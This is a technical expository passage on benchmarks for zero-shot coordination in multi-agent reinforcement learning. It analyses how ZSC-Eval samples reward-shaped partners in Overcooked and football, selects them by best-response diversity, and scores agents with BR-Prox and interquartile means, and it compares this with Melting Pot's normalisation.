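| Event in *Overcooked* | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Take an onion from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Take a dish from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Pick up a soup | −20, 0, 5, 10 |
| Put an ingredient into the pot | −20, 0, 3, 10 |
| Deliver a soup | −20, 0 |
| Stand still | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| Put an item on a counter, or take one from it | 0 |
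| Move | 0 |
| The game's reward for an order | 0.1, 1 |

The football drill has a shorter list:

| Event in Google Research Football | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Passing, catching and shooting (three events, each with its own weight) | −5, 0, 1 |
| Setting up a teammate's goal, and having the ball | 0 |
| The game's reward for a goal | 1, 5 |

Events that always have a weight of 0 don't affect any partner's reward. The software counts them anyway, because the next stage compares behaviour by how often each event occurs.

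Apart from standing still, every dislike in the kitchen has a weight of −20, so one disliked action cancels the reward for a whole onion soup. These weights are unlikely to produce an ordinary partner such as a cook who would rather not fetch onions but does so when nobody else will.

The formula adds the game's own reward in full, but the tables give it a weight of 0.1 or 1 in *Overcooked* and 1 or 5 in football. For football, the instructions that Wang and colleagues published with their code match the table. Goals are the last entry in the list of weights, and the partner's reward is the weighted sum of all the entries. The *Overcooked* table has the same format, so a weight of 0.1 probably reduces a 20-point soup to 2 points for that partner.

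The football instructions also list all 38 possible sets of weights, which show that the goal weight counts towards the limit of three non-zero weights. A football partner can therefore have at most two preferences besides scoring. There is 1 way to have none, 6 ways to have one and 12 ways to have two, and each of these 19 combinations occurs with both goal weights. If the limit applied only to the preferences, there would be 54 sets.

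Under the same rule, the *Overcooked* table would allow 166 different rewards, but Wang and colleagues trained 176 candidates in the ring-shaped kitchen alone. Either the order reward doesn't count towards the limit there, which would allow 548 rewards, or they repeated some rewards or used weights that the table doesn't list. The 176 candidates would cover nearly all of the smaller set but less than a third of the larger one.

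### A cook who won't fetch onions

Suppose a partner has a weight of −20 for taking an onion from the dispenser and 10 for taking a dish. A soup needs three onions and one dish, and both cooks can reach everything. If the weights apply only to the partner's own actions, each soup is worth the following:

| Division of work | Partner, order weight 1 | Partner, order weight 0.1 | Teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
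| Partner does everything | −60 + 10 + 20 = −30 | −60 + 10 + 2 = −48 | 20 |
| Teammate fetches the onions, partner fetches the dish | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 20 |
| Teammate does everything | 20 | 2 | 20 |

The partner gets less reward for making a soup alone than for making none. Its teammate receives only the game's reward, which depends on how quickly soups go out, not on who does which job. The teammate's best plan is therefore to fetch all the onions and let the partner bring the dishes. Splitting the onions doesn't work because the partner is penalised 20 for fetching even one, which is at least as much as its reward for the finished soup.

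The ego agent can't observe these weights, so it has to infer them from the partner's behaviour, such as repeatedly walking past the onions, and then change its own routine. If the ego agent learned in training to wait at the pot with a dish while the other cook brings onions, both cooks may end up holding dishes beside an empty pot. Reversing the two weights gives a partner that prefers onions and avoids dishes, and the same ego agent would then look like an excellent teammate.

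The weights can also produce behaviour the designer didn't intend. The bonus for taking a dish doesn't depend on whether anyone uses it, so a partner can take a dish, leave it on a counter and go back for another, earning 10 points each time. With an order weight of 0.1, each trip is worth as much as five soups. The counters eventually fill up, but until then the teammate may have to cook around the unused dishes. Whether a partner learns to do this in a given training run depends on what it happens to try.

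### Training the partner and its teammate together

After sampling a set of weights, Wang and colleagues train two new policies together in the kitchen. One receives the altered reward, r_w, and becomes the test partner, while the other receives the game's ordinary reward and becomes that partner's approximate best response. In football, one attacker receives r_w and the others receive the ordinary reward.

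All the players learn by *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After the players complete a batch of games, PPO estimates each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the result was than expected from that situation. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. One lucky batch could change a policy too much, so PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. With a common setting of 20%, if the old policy took an action half the time, PPO gives no incentive to raise its probability above 60%. The players then play new games with the updated policies, and the cycle repeats.

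Wang and colleagues largely reused the code and settings of Yu and colleagues, who list 10 million training steps for each such pair. That is 25,000 games of 400 steps.

The aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. If π_w is the partner's policy and π_a is the teammate's, two conditions must hold:

- No other policy earns more of the altered reward than π_w when playing with π_a.
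- No other policy earns more of the game's reward than π_a when playing with π_w.

The second condition is also the definition of a best response, so a single training run produces both the test partner and a teammate trained to be its best response. ZSC-Eval later uses this teammate to choose among the candidate partners and to measure how well an ego agent performs.

Two players who are both learning are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues expect them to come close because the partner's reward still favours completing the task. Training can also stop at a pair of policies that small changes don't improve, even though a completely different plan would be better. In that case, the teammate is only the best response that training found.

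The reward weights set a partner's preferences but leave many of its habits open. For example, a preference for dishes doesn't determine which side a cook passes on in a corridor. As in self-play, the partner and its teammate develop such conventions by chance during training, and another run with the same weights could produce different ones. This probably makes the pool more varied, but it also makes failures harder to interpret. An ego agent that does badly with the onion-averse cook may have adapted well to the cook's avoidance of onions but kept bumping into the cook in the corridor.

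### Filtering out hopeless candidates

Wang and colleagues include the game's reward in every partner's reward to discourage sabotage. Yu and colleagues had allowed a weight of 0 on the game's reward, which produces partners that are not directly rewarded for serving soup. ZSC-Eval's minimum weight of 0.1 rules this out, but it only weakly discourages partners from doing little.

For example, if standing still has a weight of 0.1 per step, a partner that never moves earns 40 points over 400 steps. If its order weight is also 0.1, each additional soup earns it only 2 points, the same as standing still for 20 steps. So helping is worthwhile only if an extra soup takes 20 steps of work or fewer. A soup takes 20 steps to cook in the standard kitchen, and although the partner can do other things during that time, it will probably spend much of the game standing still. With an order weight of 1,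 it would accept up to 200 steps of work for an extra soup.

Wang and colleagues also remove any candidate that can't complete a single delivery with its own best response. This is sensible for a test of cooperation, because a partner that can't deliver a soup even with a teammate trained to play with it can't be used to tell which ego agents cooperate better. Keeping such a partner would also mean dividing by zero when calculating ZSC-Eval's score.

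The effect on coverage depends on the kitchen, and the filter removes more uncooperative partners where cooperation matters most. In the Forced Coordination layout, one cook has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving area. On the supply side, the onion-averse partner would lose 60 points on the onions for each soup and gain at most 30, so it won't supply onions, and the filter removes it. In an open kitchen, a partner with the same preferences passes easily because its teammate can fetch the onions. Even an almost motionless partner can pass if its teammate can cook alone.

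The filter also can't distinguish an impossible partner from a failed training run, since neither pair delivers anything. Some of the removed candidates may have had workable preferences that the two learners never managed to combine. Wang and colleagues count their 194 candidates before this filter and don't report how many it removes. Yang and colleagues started with a smaller pool of 24 candidates per layout.

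### Weaker copies of the same partners

The candidates differ in their preferences, but all are fully trained. To vary skill as well, Wang and colleagues include earlier versions of the partners they finally select. Like Melting Pot's semi-skilled apprentice, these come from *checkpoints*, copies of a policy saved during training.

They look for a checkpoint π̂ that meets this condition:

J(BR(π), π̂) ≈ ½ · J(BR(π), π)

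BR(π) is the teammate that trained with the finished partner π. If BR(π) and π earn 200 points together, the weaker version of π is a copy with which BR(π) earns about 100. Wang and colleagues then train a new best response for each weaker copy, because the best way to work with a weak partner may differ from the best way to work with a strong one. Their example command selects 10 partners for a kitchen layout. Adding one weaker copy of each gives 20, the number they use on most layouts.

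A copy that reaches half the score doesn't necessarily have half the skill. If the teammate could earn 120 points next to a partner that stayed out of its way, a copy that brings the total down to 100 is worse than no help. In a kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, a copy with the same score would be contributing. A half-trained network is also an odd model of a human beginner. A beginner usually knows that soup goes in a dish, even if they are slow to find one, while an early checkpoint may just wander about. These copies test whether an ego agent can cope with an unreliable partner, but a good result with them is weak evidence that it can cope with human novices.

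### Who chooses the events

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people have to design the events by hand, which takes a thorough understanding of the game, and that no list is likely to be complete. Yu and colleagues noted that their own method also requires expert knowledge. To add a new game to ZSC-Eval, a researcher has to choose events that cover its common behaviours, write code to detect them, and pick weights that represent plausible preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that large language models might eventually generate the rewards.

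ZSC-Eval's event list for *Overcooked* omits which direction a cook walks in and which pot it uses, although these habits caused trouble between self-play agents and people in Carroll and colleagues' study. Test partners may still differ in these habits, but only by accident, because no reward weight applies to them. Melting Pot's designers had more freedom because their rewards could depend on where an event took place, as with the invisible line through the apple rooms. ZSC-Eval could include such events too, but a designer would first have to suspect that direction or location matters in the game.

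## How ZSC-Eval selects partners that call for different responses

Sampling preferences produces far more candidates than a test needs, and many of them behave alike. An average over the whole pool would favour an ego agent that works well with the most common kind of partner. Wang and colleagues therefore keep only 10 or 15 candidates per kitchen before adding the weaker copies. They choose candidates whose best responses differ, because partners that look different often call for the same response.

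### Superficial differences

Suppose one partner cook stands still for most of the game, and another keeps fetching dishes and leaving them on the counters. They behave very differently, but an ego agent can handle both by making the soup alone. If nine out of ten test partners were like this, 90% of the result would depend on that one skill.

*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) calls such differences superficial. In its example, two players earn a reward by reaching the same landmark. If every partner goes to landmark A, the best response is to go to A, however much their routes vary. An agent that trains only with these partners never learns to go to landmark B. If some partners go to B instead, the agent has to watch where its partner is going. More formally, two partners differ only superficially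 if the same response earns the best possible return with each, to within a small tolerance.

This work belongs to *ad hoc teamwork*, the study of agents that must cooperate with unknown partners, and its purpose was to produce better training partners. The method, BRDiv, trains several partners together with a best response to each. Let Cᵢⱼ be the expected return when partner i plays with the best response to partner j. BRDiv maximizes this sum:

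Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ)

The sum is large when every partner does well with its own best response and badly with the others'. In a grid game where both players must reach the same corner, and in a foraging game, agents trained on BRDiv's partners generally did better with unfamiliar, competent partners than agents trained on partners chosen for varied movements. In these two games, the BRDiv value of a training set correlated with the agent's later return at 0.77 and 0.80. BRDiv did worse in a cooking game, where many test partners could do only part of the task.

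### Covering every best response

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, defined what a good set of partners should achieve. A *coverage set* contains at least one best response to every possible partner in a game. It is a *minimum coverage set* if removing any member would leave some partner without a best response. An agent that can play every policy in such a set, and can work out which one its partner calls for, can play a best response to any partner in the game.

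They also found that BRDiv can miss part of the set. In one of their games, the two players' reward depends on which corners they reach:

| | Partner goes to A | Partner goes to B | Partner goes to C | Partner goes to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes to A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent goes to B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent goes to C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **Agent goes to D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

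The best response is always to go to the partner's corner, so the minimum coverage set has four members. With four partners, BRDiv's formula multiplies each matching pair's return by seven and subtracts twice each mismatched return. Partners heading for A, B, C and D score 7 × 36 − 2 × 48 = 156. Two partners heading for A and two for B score higher, at 7 × 40 − 2 × 40 = 200, but an agent trained with them never learns to go to C and would earn 6 instead of 8 with a partner heading there.

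Rahman, Cui and Stone's algorithm, L-BRDiv, only requires each response to beat the others by a small margin when paired with its own partner, so it doesn't avoid corner C just because going to A also earns something with a partner at C. Unlike BRDiv, L-BRDiv found all four corners. In the foraging game, where each of the six possible orders of collecting three objects needs its own response, L-BRDiv found five in three runs and four in another.

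BRDiv is still in use. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses it to generate ten partners at a time. With that paper's fixed weights, the duplicated corners in the game above would still score higher, by 60 to 48. A code repository hosted by the University of Stuttgart uses BRDiv to make partners for evaluation instead of training.

ZSC-Eval also applies the idea to evaluation, but it selects partners after training them. This avoids a problem that Rahman, Cui and Stone describe, in which partners trained to do badly with other agents' best responses can learn to sabotage any agent that doesn't behave exactly like their intended teammate. ZSC-Eval's partners are rewarded for satisfying their own preferences, not for being hard to work with.

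### From event counts to a determinant

ZSC-Eval's measure has almost the same name, BR-Div, but it compares behaviour and not returns. Wang and colleagues have each candidate play with its approximate best response and count how often each event on their list occurs. The average counts for policy i form a vector, θᵢ. The similarity of two policies is the dot product of their vectors:

Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

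ZSC-Eval calculates the similarity of two policies by multiplying their counts for each event and adding up the results. The similarities within a set of policies form a square matrix K, and the diversity of the set is the determinant of K. *Partner diversity*, or P-Div, is this determinant for the partners' own vectors of event counts. *Best-response diversity*, or BR-Div, is the determinant for the vectors of their best responses.

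The determinant equals the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two vectors, the shape is a parallelogram, and its squared area is

det K = |θ₁|² · |θ₂|² · sin²φ

where φ is the angle between them. Each additional vector multiplies the squared volume by the square of its height above the space that the earlier vectors span. DPPy's *Exact sampling*, part of the manual for a software library, describes the same base-times-height calculation. A vector that is merely a mixture of the earlier ones has no height, which makes the determinant zero. ZSC-Eval would therefore never choose the duplicated corners over all four, as long as its events distinguished one corner from another.

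### Choosing two of three partners

Suppose there are three candidates and only two kinds of event, with these invented counts on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Candidate | Its own behaviour | Its best response's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

With two events, the determinant for a pair of vectors (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is (x₁y₂ − x₂y₁)². The three possible pairs score as follows:

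| Pair | P-Div | BR-Div |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | **1** | 0.01 |
| A and C | 0.36 | **1** |
| B and C | 0.64 | 0.81 |

P-Div selects A and B, whose behaviour has nothing in common. But their best responses are almost identical, so an ego agent that has learned to play with A will probably do well with B too. BR-Div selects A and C, which behave more alike than A and B do, but the best response to one involves only the first kind of event and the best response to the other involves only the second.

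### Searching for the best set

Checking every possible set is easy with three candidates but infeasible with 176, which allow about 6 quadrillion sets of 10. Wang and colleagues instead draw sets at random from a *determinantal point process* (DPP), which makes the probability of each set proportional to its determinant. In the example, the BR-Div values add up to 1.82, so a draw produces A and C with probability 1/1.82, or 55%, B and C with probability 45%, and A and B with probability only 0.5%.

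A single draw can miss the best set, so Wang and colleagues draw repeatedly and keep the set with the highest determinant. In the example, the chance that ten draws never produce A and C is about 0.03%. Their example command for a real kitchen appears to request a million draws. That covers a tiny fraction of the possible sets, but better sets are more likely to be drawn. The search can still miss the best set, and another laboratory that repeats it may get different partners.

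Wang and colleagues describe the selected partners as representative. The partners cover different demands, but they don't reflect how common each kind of partner is among the candidates. If 90 out of 100 candidates were copies of A and the rest were copies of C, BR-Div would still pick one of each. This is useful for finding out what an agent can't do, but the average result doesn't predict how the agent will do with partners who turn up in other proportions.

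### What each measure selected

For the Coordination Ring kitchen, Wang and colleagues used BR-Div and P-Div separately to select sets of 2 to 15 partners from 176 candidates, then calculated the BR-Div of the resulting sets. The sets chosen by BR-Div scored higher. This was bound to happen if the search worked, since it looks for the set with the highest BR-Div. The comparison shows that P-Div is a poor substitute for BR-Div, but not that BR-Div makes a better test.

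The plots of the partners' behaviour are more informative. In Coordination Ring, the ten partners selected by BR-Div used the counters more than the ten selected by P-Div. In a larger kitchen, Asymmetric Coordination, the partners selected by BR-Div also delivered soup on both sides of the room. Partners who pass items across a counter seem to need a different kind of help than those who carry everything themselves.

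Part of this difference may come from the event list. The plots show counts for 14 kinds of event, six of which involve putting an onion, dish or soup on a counter or picking one up from there. Two best responses that use counters differently can therefore differ in up to six counts, while two that differ only in how often they stand still differ in one.

For two other kitchens, Wang and colleagues reduced the counts to two dimensions by *principal component analysis*, which finds the combinations of counts that vary most. They report that the BR-Div selection shows the most varied behaviour, even more than the P-Div selection, but they give no numerical measure of the spread. The result is surprising because P-Div directly maximizes the diversity of the partners' own behaviour. Either the search for the P-Div set failed to find the most diverse set, or, as seems more likely, a set can be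 more spread out on a two-dimensional plot without having more volume in the full set of counts.

### How many partners the determinant can tell apart

With m event counts, the determinant is zero for every set of more than m partners, because at most m vectors in an m-dimensional space can be linearly independent. The three-candidate example has only two events, and B's best-response vector is exactly 0.9 times A's plus 0.1 times C's. The set of all three partners therefore has a BR-Div of zero, the same as three copies of A.

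In the *Overcooked* plots, Wang and colleagues list the 14 events separately for each of the two players, which makes 28 counts. The selection presumably uses all 28, at least in Asymmetric Coordination, where they chose 15 partners. With only 14 counts, every set of 15 would have had a determinant of zero, so the search could not have ranked one set above another. The largest set with a nonzero determinant probably has fewer than 28 partners, because some counts depend on others. If every soup is worth 20 points, for example, a player's delivery reward is always 20 times the number of deliveries, so counting both doesn't allow a larger set.

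In the Coordination Ring comparison, diversity first rises as the sets get larger, then falls until it appears to reach zero. Wang and colleagues guess that the larger sets include correlated partners and that a value of zero means an exact linear dependence. But the plot's vertical axis goes up to 40,000, so a determinant of 100 would also look like zero.

The rise and fall follows from the base-times-height rule. A new partner increases the determinant if its best response's vector has a height above 1, and decreases it if the height is below 1. The height depends on the units of the counts, so the peak doesn't identify the ideal number of test partners. Wang and colleagues rightly caution that only sets of the same size can be compared.

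### Busy best responses have an advantage

A determinant depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angles between them. If a best response triggers every event three times as often, its vector is three times as long and the determinant is nine times as large, although the balance between events hasn't changed.

Wang and colleagues define the vectors as plain event counts, but their published values suggest that they scaled the counts first. Ten soups need 30 onions and 10 dishes. If one best response fetched all the onions and another all the dishes, these two events alone would give a determinant of (30 × 10)² = 90,000, and including more events could only increase it. No set in the Coordination Ring comparison has a determinant above about 40,000. The behaviour plots also show "normalized" counts, which run from 0 to about 1. The paper doesn't explain how the scaling works.

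Putting every event on the same scale stops frequent events, such as standing still, from dominating the result. It also gives rare events more influence, so a habit that appears once or twice a game can matter as much as fetching dozens of onions. And it leaves busy best responses with an advantage, as this invented example shows:

| Pair of best responses | Angle between them | BR-Div | BR-Div if every vector had length 1 |
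|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet: (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) | 90° | 0.008 | 1 |
| Busy: (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) | 13° | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The busy pair score 16 times as high as the quiet pair, even though the quiet pair have nothing in common. This could bias the test against partners who need the ego agent to stay out of the way. In a narrow kitchen, the best response to a fast cook who wants to do everything may be to stand in a corner, which triggers almost no events except standing still. Dividing each vector by its length would remove busy pairs' advantage, but would also turn small accidents in a mostly idle game into large differences.

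### Differences that the counts miss or invent

Two best responses can have the same counts and still be incompatible. In the ring-shaped kitchen, one partner may need a teammate who walks clockwise and another a teammate who walks anticlockwise. Both teammates might fetch the same number of onions and deliver the same number of soups, so their vectors would be identical. Any set that included both partners would then have a BR-Div of zero, so the selection would avoid choosing both. Counts also ignore order, so they couldn't distinguish the six orders in which three objects can be collected in the foraging game.

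BR-Div can also make the opposite error and count two partners as different because of superficial differences between their best responses. Some partners have several equally good best responses, and a training run finds only one of them. Suppose two partners would each score equally well with a teammate who carries onions to the pot or one who passes them over the counter. If one run happens to produce a carrier and the other a passer, BR-Div counts the partners as different, although either teammate would suit both. A best response that picked up a strange habit in training can cause the same problem, and a search for unusual vectors is likely to select that response's partner.

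Researchers could detect both kinds of error with the returns that BRDiv uses. To check a selection of ten for false differences, they could pair each partner with all ten best responses, which takes 100 pairings. If a partner did as well with another partner's best response as with its own, the two would be at least partly redundant. To find differences that don't show up in the counts, they would have to test the whole pool, which takes 176 × 176 = 30,976 pairings. At ten games each, that is about 310,000 games, or 7% of the 4.4 million needed to train the candidates at 25,000 games per pair.

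## How the two suites turn returns into scores

A return of 95 points in a kitchen can be close to the best known return or far below it, depending on the partner. *ROTATE* (2025), which introduced a way to train ego agents with partners that expose their weaknesses, lists the highest return found with each of its test partners. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, this is 97 points with a scripted bot that only puts onions in pots and 286 with the strongest self-play bot. An ego agent that earns 95 with both gets nearly the best known return with the onion bot, but only a third of it with the self-play bot.

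An average of raw returns mixes the ego agent's skill with its partners' skill. Agapiou and colleagues also note that Melting Pot's games have very different reward scales, so the games with the largest numbers would dominate a raw average. Both suites rescale returns before averaging them. Melting Pot compares each agent with the best and worst agents in the same scenario, while ZSC-Eval compares it with a teammate trained for the same partner.

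### Melting Pot's scale

For each scenario, Leibo and colleagues rescale the focal per-capita returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1:

score = (R̄ − R̄_worst) / (R̄_best − R̄_worst)

This is called *min-max normalisation*. Two agents are meant to mark the ends of the scale. The *random agent* ignores what it sees and chooses among all actions with equal probability. An *exploiter* trains directly on one test scenario, including its bots, for up to a billion steps. The rules forbid the agents under test from training on test scenarios. If the random agent earns 10, the exploiter 110 and a trained agent 60, the trained agent's score is (60 − 10)/(110 − 10) = 0.5.

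The score also depends on who else took part. If a new agent earns 210 in the same scenario, the agent that scored 0.5 drops to 0.25 without having changed. If every agent earns between 10.0 and 10.4, the formula still spreads their scores from 0 to 1. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same end points.

### Where the end points fail

Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in version 2.0 where the exploiter did no better than the random agent. Five of these come from a two-player version of rock, paper, scissors, where a replacement exploiter trained with a different algorithm did well. The other 11 include four cooking scenarios, three from King of the Hill and one from Clean Up.

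Leibo and colleagues had already seen exploiters fail in 2021, for two reasons. In King of the Hill, an exploiter that starts as a beginner has trouble learning to beat the strong bots. Agents in self-play learn more easily because their opponents improve at the same rate. In Clean Up, exploiters fail because each one maximizes only its own reward in a game that requires cooperation. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share their rewards might give a better upper bound.

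When the exploiter fails, the best of the ordinary agents sets the top of the scale and gets a score of 1, however badly it played. The bottom of the scale can go wrong too. These invented numbers show the effect of each failure:

| | Random agent | Exploiter | Tested agent | Good play would earn | Tested agent's score | Score if good play set the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both end points work | 10 | 110 | 60 | 110 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
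| Exploiter fails | 10 | 10 | 20 | 110 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Random agent does terribly | −100 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.5 |

The last row resembles what happened in Coins. In this game, agents that defect against each other usually earn around zero, and agents that cooperate earn a lot. The random agent's return was a large negative number, so the other agents' scores looked good by comparison. Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate. A better exploiter would only partly fix this, because an agent that earns nothing would still get 0.5, as the table shows.

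In one cooking scenario, the random agent did better than every other agent. The bots there were competent cooks, and the random agent helped by "staying out of the way", while the trained agents interfered with them. A high score in this scenario is therefore weak evidence of an agent's cooking ability. In two Territory scenarios, the random agent beat some but not most of the trained agents.

Agapiou and colleagues disclose these cases and warn that the normalised scores look artificially high where exploiters failed. They also plot the raw returns for each scenario, which readers need to check before taking a high score as a sign of good play.

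### ZSC-Eval's comparison with a best response

Wang and colleagues had two objections to average returns as a measure of zero-shot coordination. A return by itself doesn't show how much performance an agent loses with unfamiliar partners, and an average ignores the differences in what partners are capable of. Their alternative, *best-response proximity* (BR-Prox), starts with a ratio for each partner σ:

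J(π, σ) / J(BR(σ), σ)

The numerator is the ego agent π's return with this partner, and the denominator is the return of the partner's approximate best response. In football, where several partners can play at once, each combination of partners has its own best response.

Suppose two ego agents each play with a strong partner and a weak one:

| | Strong partner | Weak partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
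| Return of the best response | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Return of ego agent 1 | 60 | 18 | 39 |
| Ratio for ego agent 1 | 60/100 = **0.6** | 18/20 = **0.9** | 0.75 |
| Return of ego agent 2 | 70 | 8 | 39 |
| Ratio for ego agent 2 | 70/100 = **0.7** | 8/20 = **0.4** | 0.55 |

The two agents have the same average return because agent 2's extra 10 points with the strong partner offset its lower return with the weak one. The ratios show that agent 1 gets nearly all of the return possible with the weak partner, while agent 2 gets less than half.

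Wang and colleagues' football results show why a reference point helps when interpreting a low return. The best ego agents scored about 0.4 goals per game, but their BR-Prox was about 0.8, which implies that even the best responses scored in only about half of the games.

A ratio gives weak partners more influence than a raw average does. A soup is worth 20 points, so the weak partner's best response delivers one soup per game on average. An ego agent that delivers one soup in nine games out of ten and none in the other loses 0.1 from its ratio with that partner. It would lose as much with the strong partner only if it fell one soup short in every other game. Wang and colleagues play 50 games with each partner in *Overcooked*, which reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it.

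Dividing by the best response's return also makes sense only if zero is a meaningful minimum return. It is in the kitchens, where players cannot lose points. In a game with negative returns, such as Coins, an agent that earned −10 where the best response earned −5 would get a ratio of 2, so worse play would produce a higher score. Melting Pot's formula avoids this by subtracting the worst return first.

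Even in a kitchen, an ego agent that contributes nothing can have a BR-Prox above zero. If a partner can earn 80 points alone and 100 with its best response, an ego agent that stands in a corner gets 0.8. Melting Pot's random agent partly guards against this by showing how much the bots achieve with a useless co-player. ZSC-Eval has no such comparison, so a high BR-Prox in an open kitchen can partly reflect how well the partners manage alone.

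### Averaging away a failure

Wang and colleagues combine the ratios by taking their *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. They took this method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), which recommends it for comparing learning algorithms because it is robust to outliers and needs fewer training runs to give a reliable result.

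Suppose an ego agent scores 0 with two of eight partners and 0.8 with the other six. The interquartile mean drops both zeros and two of the 0.8s, then averages the four scores that remain:

| Scores with eight partners | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.8** |
| 0.8 with every partner | 0.8 | **0.8** |

The interquartile mean can give an agent that fails completely with a quarter of its partners the same score as one that works well with all of them. For example, five training runs with 20 partners produce 100 scores. If the ego agent scores 0 with the same five partners in every run and 0.8 with the rest, the interquartile mean drops all 25 zeros and is still 0.8. With a sixth such partner, the interquartile mean would be 0.72 and the ordinary mean 0.56.

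Dropping extreme scores is easier to justify when they come from chance. For example, a training run may collapse because of an unlucky start, while another run of the same algorithm may be fine. But ZSC-Eval chose its test partners because their best responses differ, so a partner whose score it drops may be the only one that tests a particular skill.

The choice between the interquartile mean and the median matters even with training runs. *SUN* (2026), a study of how single agents explore, found that one version of its method ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median on one of its measures. This version had collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean left those runs out. A rival method that was weak but stable ranked higher by the median.

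There is still a good reason to trim BR-Prox. A ratio can't fall below 0 in a kitchen, but it can rise far above 1 if the best response was badly trained. With eight partners, changing one ratio from 0.8 to 3 would raise the ordinary mean by more than a quarter of a point. The interquartile mean prevents this, but it discards real failures along with faulty measurements.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't show how much results vary between partners. They recommend also reporting a 95% confidence interval and the *interquartile range*, which runs from the value a quarter of the way up the sorted scores to the value three quarters of the way up. In the example with two failures, one common method gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8. A reader might suspect a problem but couldn't tell that the agent had scored 0 with anyone. If only one of the eight partners had produced a 0, the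 range would be 0.8 to 0.8, with no sign of the failure. In general, the range can miss any failure that affects less than a quarter of the scores.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the experiment has measured the average. *ROTATE* calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the training runs for each partner. An agent that always fails with the same two partners and always scores 0.8 with the others would therefore have an interval of zero width, since every resample gives the same average. More training runs can narrow the interval without making the agent any safer to deploy.

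Reporting the lowest score would supply the missing information. *ROTATE* uses the ordinary mean as its main result and also reports the worst result with any test partner. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, its agents had a median normalised return of about 0.64 but averaged 0.39 with their worst partner. The paper that recommended the interquartile mean also offers the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 1, the optimality gap would be 0.4 for the agent with two failures and 0.2 for the consistent one.

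### When an ego agent beats the best response

Apart from chance variation between games, no agent can do better with a partner than that partner's true best response. A BR-Prox above 1 therefore usually means that the denominator is too low. Suppose the best possible return with some partner is 100, but the teammate trained for it earns only 50. An ego agent that earns 60 then gets a ratio of 1.2 instead of 0.6.

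This happened in *JaxAHT* (2026), which introduced a software library for ad hoc teamwork. It trained a best response to each test partner for 10 million steps, then paired every best response with every partner and used the highest return with each partner as that partner's upper limit. Some ego agents tested later still exceeded these limits. *JaxAHT* attributes this to the agents' training with a variety of partners, which taught them skills that carry over. A best response that learns from scratch has only one partner to learn from, and this partner may be hard to learn with.

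Leibo and colleagues similarly explain why exploiters failed in King of the Hill. An exploiter is Melting Pot's version of an approximate best response. Both suites assume that training directly on the test will produce the best result, but that assumption is weakest with difficult co-players, where a good reference point would be most useful.

The mistake is at least visible when a ratio exceeds 1. If the ego agent in the example had earned 45, its ratio would have been a plausible 0.9, twice the correct value. Such an error gives the partner more weight in an ordinary average and can change which scores the interquartile mean drops. It doesn't change how ego agents rank with that partner, because it raises all their ratios by the same factor.

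*JaxAHT* and *ROTATE* both raise a partner's limit whenever any tested agent exceeds it. This keeps scores at or below 1 and moves the limits closer to the true best responses. But it makes the scale depend on which agents are tested, as in Melting Pot, so a strong new agent can lower the other agents' scores. Papers that use this method need to publish their limits, as *ROTATE* does, so that others can recalculate the scores.

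### What happens to the bots

Melting Pot's main score counts only the focal players' returns, so an agent can raise it by exploiting its co-players. In the prisoner's dilemma game, defecting against a cooperative bot improves the focal score but leaves the bot with nothing and lowers the pair's combined reward from 6 to 5.

Adding up everyone's returns wouldn't work across the whole suite. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the total is always zero in a zero-sum game, whatever the players do. They and Leibo and colleagues instead propose secondary measures, partly because the effect on the bots may indicate how an agent would affect people. The *background per-capita return* is the bots' average return, rescaled from 0 to 1 like the focal return. The other measure is the equality of the bots' returns:

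Q = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁺| / (2m · Σᵢ rᵢ⁺)

Here m is the number of bots, and rᵢ⁺ is bot i's return, with negative returns counted as 0. The formula adds up the differences between all pairs of bots and compares them with the bots' total return. The fraction is the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality. Some invented returns for four bots show how the measure behaves:

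| Returns of four bots | Average return | Equality, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20, 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 0.625 |
| 40, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 40, −40, −40, −40 | −20 | 0.25 |

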